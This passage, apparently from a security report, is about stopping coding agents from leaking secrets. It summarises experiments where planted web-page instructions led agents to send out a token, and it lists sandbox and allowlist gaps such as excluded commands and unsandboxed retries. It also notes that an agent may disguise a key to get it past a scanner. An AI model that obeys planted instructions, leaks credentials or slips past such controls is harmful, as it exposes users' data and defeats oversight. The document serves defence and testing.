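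Rahman and Kim (August 2026) used harder attacks in *The Framing Gap*. They gave an agent a fake access token and a rule against sending the token anywhere except one trusted host. The agent then read a web page with planted instructions and chose a single action.

The tests covered OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini and four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. When openly asked for the token, GPT-4o never leaked it in 200 trials. When the instructions made sending the token look like a routine part of the task, GPT-4o leaked it in 64 of 160 trials, including every trial with the two most effective wordings. Rewording greatly raised the attack's success rate on five of the six models.

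The table gives the results for reworded attacks, except in the two filter rows, where the attack also told the agent to disguise the token:

| Defence | Model | Leaks without it | Leaks with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input channel for untrusted text | Llama 3.1 8B | 21% | 39% |
| SecAlign, which trains a model to ignore planted instructions | Llama 3.1 8B | 21% | 33% |
| Filter for the token, with disguises it was designed to undo | GPT-4o | 57% | 0% |
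| The same filter, with other disguises | GPT-4o | 33% | 33% |
| Allowlist with one trusted host | Llama 3.1 8B | 21% | 0% |
| Separate planner and reader | Llama 3.1 8B | 21% | 0% |

Two runs of the same GPT-4o test gave 64 and 51 leaks in 160 trials, so small differences between rows mean little. The safest reading of the first two rows is that neither defence helped.

The filter rows show the weakness of content inspection most clearly. The improved filter stopped every disguise its designers had planned for and made no difference to the rest. This explains why content filters did well in *Silent Egress*, where the attacks used simple, explicit instructions.

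A content check using a separate model did better. Told to look for instructions to disclose or transmit a secret, the model flagged all 80 reworded pages and no clean ones. Rahman and Kim call this an upper bound because the prompt described the attack. They also tried 48 attacks on the ChatGPT product, which resisted all of them, but the test couldn't show which of its protections was responsible.

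They conclude that a reliable defence should check where data is going or where it came from, because an attacker can always reword an instruction or disguise the data.

### A hostname is only part of a destination

Rahman and Kim recorded zero leaks with the allowlist because of how they defined a leak. They counted a trial as a leak through a request only if the token went to a host other than the trusted one, and an allowlist blocks exactly those requests. They acknowledge this and limit their claim to cases where the set of legitimate destinations is closed.

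Data can still leak through a shared host on the allowlist. If the trusted host had been github.com and the agent had pushed the token to the repository stranger/notes, the allowlist would have let the push through, and the experiment would have counted the trial as safe. *Silent Egress* doesn't cover this case either, because its attacker used a domain outside the allowlist.

Real allowlists are much broader than the ones these two papers tested. *Permission Denied* (2026), a test of coding agents in restricted environments, uses a fixed list of 205 domains adapted from Anthropic's defaults for Claude Code on the web. The two papers' results of zero don't apply to a list that broad.

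The conclusion still holds if the check covers the whole destination. *Environment Steering* (2026), which generates security policies for agents, treats an email recipient or a bank account as the destination. It considers an allowlist sufficient when the user's trusted task names that destination. For Acme, the destination is a repository on GitHub, a project at the logging service or an account at the model provider. Acme's path rules, log collector and model gateway check or fix the destination at that level. Public destinations such as acme/sdk still need separate treatment.

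#### Following data from its source

A provenance check follows data from where it entered the system. It can mark a secret and refuse to send anything derived from that secret to an unapproved destination, even if the agent has rewritten it. Lan and colleagues propose marking untrusted text instead, so that a web page can't influence a network request without a person's approval.

Both approaches need access to the agent's internals, which most commercial products don't provide. They are also awkward for coding agents, because almost everything Acme's agent writes derives from acme/app, including the commits it should push. Both therefore still need an accurate list of permitted repositories.

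### Keeping secrets away from untrusted text

Another approach is to ensure that no component both holds a secret and reads text from strangers. Rahman and Kim tested a simple version in which a planner held the token and chose the actions but never saw the web page, which a separate reader summarised without holding the token.

No reworded attack succeeded in 80 trials. A planted instruction could still distort the reader's summary, but the reader had no secret to reveal. The paper isn't entirely consistent about the planner. It reports no leaks in 100 trials with the openly worded attacks but later mentions one in 100.

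The agent still produced a useful summary in nine of ten trials with clean pages. This was an easy test, because the planner could decide what to do without knowing what the page said. Rahman and Kim note that CaMeL, the published design theirs is based on, loses much more usefulness on tasks where the next step depends on the content.

In coding, the plan often depends on what the agent reads. To fix a bug, Acme's agent has to read the bug report, decide which files matter and change them. The planner needs to read the report to make those decisions, but if the reader passes on the full text, any instruction planted in it reaches the planner too.

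A compromise is to let the reader return only fixed kinds of answer, such as a version number, a date or a choice from a short list. An agent with no access to acme/app could look up which version of a library fixes a flaw and return only the number. This suits small factual questions, but the agent receiving the answer doesn't get the explanations and sample code that make documentation useful.

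Separation doesn't help against a malicious dependency, which can read the source code whatever the model sees, so destination controls remain necessary.

### Recording normal traffic

Monitoring can reveal a mistake in the rules, such as a path that was too broad. The procedure has four steps:

1. Log every outgoing request at the proxy, including refused ones.
2. Record normal traffic for a few weeks, on projects whose loss would do little harm.
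3. Have a person review the repositories and accounts that appear, and remove any that Acme doesn't recognise.
4. Turn on alerts for departures from the reviewed record.

The log needs enough detail to separate a push to acme/app from a push to stranger/notes:

| Field | What to record | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Time, sandbox and program | Shows which task to stop |
| Method | GET, POST or another method | Helps separate reads from writes |
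| Destination | Host and path, without the query string | Identifies the repository |
| Account | A fingerprint of the credential, and the account name if the proxy knows it | Reveals a new key |
| Size | Bytes sent | Reveals unusual uploads |
| Decision | Allowed or refused, and the rule that matched | Reveals repeated attempts |

A fingerprint is a hash that lets the proxy recognise a key without storing it. The query string can contain credentials or stolen data, so storing it would make the log a target. If the query string includes the customer's ID, the proxy can extract the ID and discard the rest.

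Nightfall's *Git Push* describes a product that collects similar details on developers' computers. The product records the URL that received the push, the repository's configured remotes and the program that ran git. It compares the URL with a list of approved organisations, such as `github.com/my-company-org/*`, and can block the push or just record it. Because it runs on the computer, it also works for git over SSH, which Acme's proxy can't read.

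Nightfall checks only where a push is going, not the code in it. It works only on macOS and Windows, doesn't block every program that can push, and allows any push it can't evaluate. Acme could use it to record what agents do on laptops, but shouldn't rely on it to contain hostile code.

DLP products can help with the second step. The September 2026 edition of Cloudflare's *Data Loss Prevention* describes Passive Detection, which samples a company's traffic and shows what sensitive data it contains and where that data goes, without the company having to write any rules first.

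The review in the third step matters because the recording period may include an attack. For example, a system that learned from the traffic on OpenAI's package proxy in late May could have treated the agents' notes to each other as normal.

### Four alerts

| Alert | Harmless cause | What to check first |
|---|---|---|
| First push to a repository | A developer started a new project | Who owns the repository and who can read it |
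| New ingest key | Acme replaced an old key | Whether the key is on Acme's own list |
| Unusual upload volume | Someone added large images or test files | Which account received the data |
| Repeated refusals | A tool update needs a new host | Which program made the requests |

If Acme's path rules name every permitted repository, a push to any other repository appears as a refusal. A single refused push to an unknown repository should trigger an alert, while refused downloads need to trigger one only after several. The first-push alert matters more when a rule is broad, such as one that permits everything under Acme's organisation.

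Acme can use the same automatic stop for the first two alerts as for its package proxy, because each points to a specific repository or key, and checking its owner takes a few minutes. An alert on upload volume doesn't identify an owner, so someone has to work out what the data was. It will also miss a single stolen credential, as would a rate limit on log events.

### How many alerts a reviewer would face

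Suppose Acme runs 40 sandboxes that each make 150 uploads a day, for 6,000 in total. Of these, 1,000 are git pushes, which change 300 lines on average. Acme also starts one new repository a day. A reviewer needs five minutes for each alert.

The example assumes a false-alarm rate of 1% for the volume alerts. Mishra ran three secret scanners on real open-source code and got between 0.034 and 0.233 findings per thousand lines. The example treats all of those findings as false alarms and assumes that Acme's changes produce them at the same rate.

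| Alert | What the rule checks each day | False alarms a day | Review time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual size of a single upload | 6,000 uploads | 60 | 5 hours |
| Unusual daily total for a sandbox | 40 totals | 0.4 | 2 minutes |
| Possible secret in a push | 300,000 lines | 10 to 70 | 50 minutes to nearly 6 hours |
| First push to a repository | 1 new repository | 1 | 5 minutes |

Suppose one real theft happens in a month of 20 working days, and every rule catches it. The reviewer would find it among 1,200 false alarms from the single-upload rule, or among eight from the daily totals. A reviewer who has dismissed hundreds of harmless alerts in a row is likely to dismiss the real one too, much as users stop reading approval requests.

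The daily totals cause fewer alerts because there are fewer checks, each with the same error rate. They are also less sensitive, since a day's ordinary traffic can hide a small theft. The first-push rule avoids this trade-off because it ignores size, so even a push of a few kilobytes to an unfamiliar fork triggers it.

The number of false positives from secret scanning depends heavily on the tool. *Argus* (2025) ran several scanners on the same ten popular GitHub repositories and counted 131 false positives from Whispers, 370 from TruffleHog and 635 from Gitleaks. Whispers had the fewest partly because it covers fewer languages and file types. *SecretSifter* (2026) tested tools on values from real websites. SecretFinder produced 1,402 false positives, and only 4.3% of its findings were real. The tool that the paper introduces did best, with 86.8%. Acme should measure the false positive rate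 on its own code before deciding who will handle the findings.

The scanner can keep most flagged pushes away from the reviewer. If it refuses a push and tells the agent which line triggered the refusal, the agent can remove a real key and try again. A person then needs to review the push only when the agent can't resolve the refusal or asks for an exception. The log should keep the refused attempts, because an agent that keeps changing the same line may be trying to disguise the key instead of removing it.

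## Testing the policy and keeping it narrow

A policy can look correct and still let data out, as the package-manager block in NVIDIA's policy did. Acme can test its own policy by trying to send harmless data to an outside account that it controls.

### Preparing the test

The tester needs two accounts on each service, one in Acme's organisation and one with no connection to Acme, to represent an outsider. The test data is a made-up sentence with a different number for each test, so the tester can tell which request delivered it.

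The test sandbox should have the same policy as Acme's real ones but hold no real code or long-lived keys, because a failed test sends data outside. To test pushes to other repositories, the tester should start a new repository with one dummy file instead of cloning acme/app.

The tester should first send every forbidden request from outside the sandbox, where it ought to succeed. Otherwise, a request that fails inside the sandbox because of an expired token or a misspelt bucket name would look as if the policy had blocked it.

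A script running inside the sandbox should send the test requests. If the tester instead asks the agent to push with a stranger's token, the model may refuse, leaving the proxy untested. In Claude Code, the agent must start the script, because commands typed at Claude Code's shell prompt usually run outside the sandbox. Anthropic also advises declining if Claude offers to retry a failed command outside the sandbox.

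The tester should judge each result by checking both accounts. If Acme's proxy replaces a stranger's ingest key, the sandbox receives an acceptance message even though the stranger's project gets nothing.

### The tests and their expected results

| Test | Expected result | What an unexpected success points to |
|---|---|---|
| Push to acme/app with Acme's token | Arrives | Not applicable |
| Push to another Acme repository with a token that can write to it | Proxy refuses | A path rule that covers all of Acme's repositories, or no path rule |
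| Push to stranger/notes with the stranger's token | Proxy refuses | A hostname-only check, or a second rule that permits the git host |
| Open an issue in the stranger's public repository with Acme's token | Proxy refuses | A broad API path, or permitted GraphQL writes |
| Send a log event with Acme's ingest key | Arrives in Acme's project | Not applicable |
| Send a log event with the stranger's ingest key | Nothing in the stranger's project | A logging host still on the list, or a proxy that forwards the sandbox's key |
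| Write to the stranger's storage bucket | Proxy refuses | A wildcard over storage names, or a shared storage hostname |
| Upload a file to the model API with the stranger's key | Proxy refuses | An open file-storage path, or a gateway that forwards the key |

If Acme has turned telemetry off, both log events should fail. If it runs a collector, the sandbox sends the permitted event there without an ingest key, because it doesn't have one.

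The second push needs a temporary token that can write to both repositories. Acme's usual token works only for acme/app, so GitHub would refuse a push to another repository even if the proxy had no path rule, and the tester would wrongly attribute the refusal to the proxy. The proxy's log should also contain an entry for each refusal, with the rule that caused it. If there is no entry, something other than the policy stopped the request.

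The tester should repeat the pushes over SSH, where they should fail to connect, and repeat the storage write with a signed link instead of a key. If the proxy blocks the write that uses the key but allows the one that uses the link, it is probably checking only the headers. An ordinary model request sent with the stranger's key should add no usage to the stranger's account.

If every forbidden request succeeds, the sandbox probably isn't running. Claude Code's sandbox is off by default. If a developer turns it on but a required package is missing, Claude Code runs commands without the sandbox unless a setting forbids that.

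Testing the permitted requests matters as much as testing the forbidden ones. If the push to acme/app fails, developers will try to loosen the policy, and they may allow more than the push requires.

Enforcement software has also had flaws. In October, *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape* (Smalley, 2026) reported one in Vercel Sandbox. Acme should therefore repeat these tests after every update. Once the tests are in a script, Acme can also run them every night.

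### Traffic outside the allowlist

Passing these tests shows only that the policy works for shell commands, because that is how the script sends its requests. Agents have other ways to reach the network:

| Product | What the allowlist covers | What it doesn't cover |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code's local sandbox | Shell commands and the processes they start | Built-in web tools, hooks, local MCP servers and helper programs |
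| Anthropic's cloud environments | Most requests from the session | GitHub, MCP connectors and most hosts with a network secret |
| GitHub's Copilot cloud agent | Processes the agent starts with its Bash tool | MCP servers and setup steps |

In local Claude Code, a permission rule that lets the built-in web tool fetch a domain also lets shell commands reach that domain, but the domain list doesn't restrict the web tool. The tester can ask Claude to fetch a page from a web server the tester owns, then check the server's log. Hooks (commands that Claude Code runs automatically at set points) and local MCP servers have the developer's full access.

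Anthropic's remedy is to run the whole Claude Code process inside a container, a virtual machine or its separate sandbox runtime. Acme's sandbox already works this way, so a local MCP server inside it sends its traffic through the same proxy as everything else. A remote MCP server connects to other hosts from its own network, so only the request to that server passes through Acme's proxy.

The gap in Copilot is part of GitHub's design. GitHub described the gap in April 2026 and kept the same wording in its August edition. A dummy upload from a setup step should therefore succeed, and the tester should record it as a known gap. Acme has to review each MCP server and setup step separately to check where it connects and whose account receives the data.

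In Anthropic's cloud environments, the exempt traffic continues even if Acme sets network access to "None". Anthropic says that Claude Code's telemetry export doesn't go through the agent proxy, the component that adds network secrets, but that doesn't establish whether the export also skips the allowlist. The tester can find out by pointing the export at a server they own and leaving that server off the allowlist.

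The tester should check this table against the vendors' current documentation each time, because a new feature can add another route.

### How the allowlist grows

A policy that passes on its first day tends to widen afterwards, usually because someone is trying to finish a task.

**Approval prompts** are the most common cause. In an ordinary interactive session, Claude Code prompts the developer when a command needs a new domain. "Yes" permits the domain until the session ends, while "Yes, and don't ask again" saves a rule for future sessions. Claude Code normally saves that rule in a local settings file that git ignores, so code reviewers won't see it.

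The saved rule can apply more widely in a company with stricter settings. When an administrator requires the sandbox, Claude Code stops trusting some settings stored with the project and saves the approval in the developer's user settings instead. The domain is then allowed in every project on that machine.

Other modes skip the prompt. In auto mode, Claude lists the hosts that a command needs and a second model reviews them. The approval lasts for one command, so the allowlist doesn't grow, but no person has checked who owns the hosts. In the mode that bypasses permissions, Claude Code allows hosts that aren't on the allowlist unless an administrator has locked it.

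Merged settings widen the allowlist without any prompt. Claude Code reads settings from the company, the developer and the project. If a setting takes a single value, Claude Code uses the one from the highest level, but it combines lists from all levels. If Acme's managed list has four domains, a project adds six others and a developer adds three more, the sandbox permits 13. If Acme cut its own list to three, the sandbox would still permit 12.

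Copilot combines the organisation's rules with each repository's in the same way. GitHub's *Organization firewall settings for Copilot cloud agent* (2026) introduced central controls in April, but by default each repository decides whether to use the firewall.

**Excluded tools** do the most damage. When a program fails in Claude Code's sandbox, a developer can add it to a list of commands that run outside, with no network proxy and no limits on files. Anthropic's troubleshooting advice suggests this for several tools that can move code or data:

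- On macOS, git over SSH fails inside the sandbox.
- GitHub's command-line tool may reject certificates there.
- Docker doesn't work in the sandbox at all.

Anthropic warns that git commands excluded from the sandbox can reach any host. An exclusion made to fix pushes to acme/app therefore also permits pushes to stranger/notes. Anthropic also suggests switching the remote to HTTPS and keeping the command inside the sandbox, which is the better option for git.

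A developer's rule that lets a command run without asking can have a similar effect, because it also approves a retry outside the sandbox if the command fails.

### Locking the policy with managed settings

Managed settings are settings that a company's administrators deploy, and developers can't normally override them. These are the ones that keep Claude Code's sandbox narrow:

| Managed setting | What it prevents | Its limit |
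|---|---|---|
| `sandbox.enabled: true` | A developer turning the sandbox off | Covers only shell commands |
| `sandbox.failIfUnavailable: true` | Claude Code starting without a working sandbox | Stops Claude Code from starting on native Windows |
| `sandbox.allowUnsandboxedCommands: false` | Retries outside the sandbox | Excluded commands still run outside |
| `sandbox.network.allowManagedDomainsOnly: true` | New domains from prompts, projects and developers | Doesn't restrict the built-in web tools |
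| `allowManagedPermissionRulesOnly: true` | Developers' and projects' own rules for those web tools | Also discards their deny rules, so Acme has to copy the useful ones |

A looser setting, `sandbox.network.strictAllowlist`, refuses unknown hosts without prompting but still accepts domains that a developer adds to their own settings. It suits a team that trusts its developers to edit the list but doesn't want them approving hosts during a task.

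None of these settings fully controls exclusions. Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool*, from June 2026, says a developer can always add commands to the excluded list. In later versions, an administrator who requires the sandbox can make Claude Code ignore exclusions stored with a project, but the developer's own exclusions still apply. This is a good reason to enforce Acme's allowlist outside the developer's machine as well.

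For Copilot, the organisation's owner should set the firewall to "Enabled" and turn off custom rules for repositories. Repository administrators then can't switch the firewall off or add destinations.

#### Sessions that miss the policy

Acme can deliver managed settings to each device or from Anthropic's servers. Neither method reaches every kind of session:

| Where Claude Code runs | Settings on the device | Settings from Anthropic's servers |
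|---|---|---|
| Developer's machine | Apply | Apply |
| Anthropic-hosted cloud session | Don't apply | Apply |
| Claude Tag (the Slack integration), hosted by Anthropic | Don't apply | Don't apply |
| Cowork on the user's machine | Apply | Don't apply |
| Cowork in a full virtual machine or run remotely | Don't apply | Don't apply |

When a developer's machine has policy settings from both Anthropic's servers and a local file, Claude Code by default uses the server's settings and ignores most of the file's. If Acme puts its sandbox rules in a file on each laptop and a colleague later sets a default model on the server, the server's settings become the main policy. The file's domain lock would still apply, but its other sandbox settings could stop working.

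Claude Code's status screen shows which source it used and which it skipped, so Acme should check that screen on a few machines after each change. If file permissions stop Claude Code from reading the managed file and there is no other administrator policy, the session starts without one.

Administrators can also weaken the domain lock. It combines the lists from every source they control, so another team's policy file can add a domain to Acme's locked list. A developer with administrator rights on a laptop can edit the policy file, and no managed setting restricts other programs on that laptop.

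Cloud environments need separate attention because Anthropic has no organisation-wide allowlist for them. An owner can create a shared environment with the right allowlist, but members' personal environments keep their own allowlists.

### Reviewing the entries

Acme should keep a register of everything the allowlist permits, with an owner, a reason and an expiry date for each entry. The owner should be a named person who can say whether the work still needs it. For example:

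| Entry | Owner | Reason | Expires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch and push, acme/app | Lead developer | The agent submits its changes | 30 June 2027 |
| Read-only, registry.npmjs.org | Build engineer | Installs libraries until the internal mirror is ready | 31 March 2027 |
| Read and write, one storage bucket | Data engineer | Holds test files during a migration | 31 January 2027 |

A reason such as "needed for builds" is too vague to review. If the reason is "installs libraries until the internal mirror is ready", the next reviewer knows when to remove the allowlist entry.

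An expiry date works only if something enforces it. Acme can keep the register in a repository that requires review and generate the live policy from it every night, leaving out expired entries. This also removes domains that someone added directly to the generated policy. The owner should get a warning a week before an entry expires, because people are more likely to restore access in a hurry when a build suddenly fails.

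Before renewing an entry, the owner should check the proxy's log for recent use and ask the five review questions again, since the service may have added uploads or public forms. The owner can usually remove an entry that nobody has used for three months. The reviewer should also ask whether a narrower rule would now be enough.

The review has to cover the rules in force as well as the register. Docker's command-line tool can list a sandbox's active rules, and Claude Code's sandbox panel shows its combined settings. Claude Code can also run a hook whenever a settings file changes, which Acme could use to record new domains.

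### The first steps after a suspected leak

The work begins when an alert, a failed test or an outside report suggests that data reached a stranger's account:

1. Stop the sandbox's network access, but keep its disk.
2. Revoke every key the sandbox could read.
3. Copy the logs and anything else that could show what happened.
4. Ask the host that received the data to remove it.

**Stopping the sandbox** can take more than one step. In Anthropic's cloud environments, a change to network access reaches running sessions within about a minute but doesn't affect the exempt traffic. Acme also has to turn off the connectors, delete the secrets and revoke the GitHub access that the session uses.

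Acme should next revoke any keys that may have leaked, including those that don't appear in the outgoing traffic, since hostile code may have disguised them. Revoking a key that only the proxy held is less urgent, but Acme should check how the sandbox used it through the proxy. Acme can't revoke the attacker's own token, but it can report the token to the service that issued it. Nobody at Acme should use that token to look inside the attacker's account, because doing so could break the law and alert the attacker.

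Acme should copy Claude Code's local session files before anyone opens the program again, because it deletes files older than 30 days when it starts, according to a June 2026 edition of Anthropic's settings documentation. Acme should also save the document or package that carried the attack, because it may contain the attacker's token, and a well-designed proxy log contains only a fingerprint of that token.

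Evidence in a cloud session is harder to collect. Anthropic pauses an idle virtual machine after a few minutes and may later reclaim it. Acme has no shell of its own on the machine, so it would have to ask the agent for files, and the agent may be following the attacker's instructions. Records from GitHub and other services outside the machine are therefore more trustworthy. Commits that Claude makes in a cloud session normally include a link to the session, which can help Acme find the right transcript, but hostile code can leave the link out.

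**The request to the host** should name the exact repository, project or bucket and give the time and size of the transfer. Acme should ask the host to preserve its access records before it deletes anything, because those records may be the only evidence of who downloaded the data. The host may not share another customer's records without a legal order, but it can keep them. On GitHub, Acme should also ask about copies that remain in the fork network.

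Before restarting work, Acme should check that the sandbox doesn't start from an infected disk snapshot. Anthropic reuses a snapshot for about seven days after a setup script runs, so a malicious dependency installed by that script would return in every new session. Removing the dependency from the script makes Anthropic rebuild the snapshot. Acme can then add a nightly test that tries to send data out by the same route, using the tester's own account in place of the attacker's.
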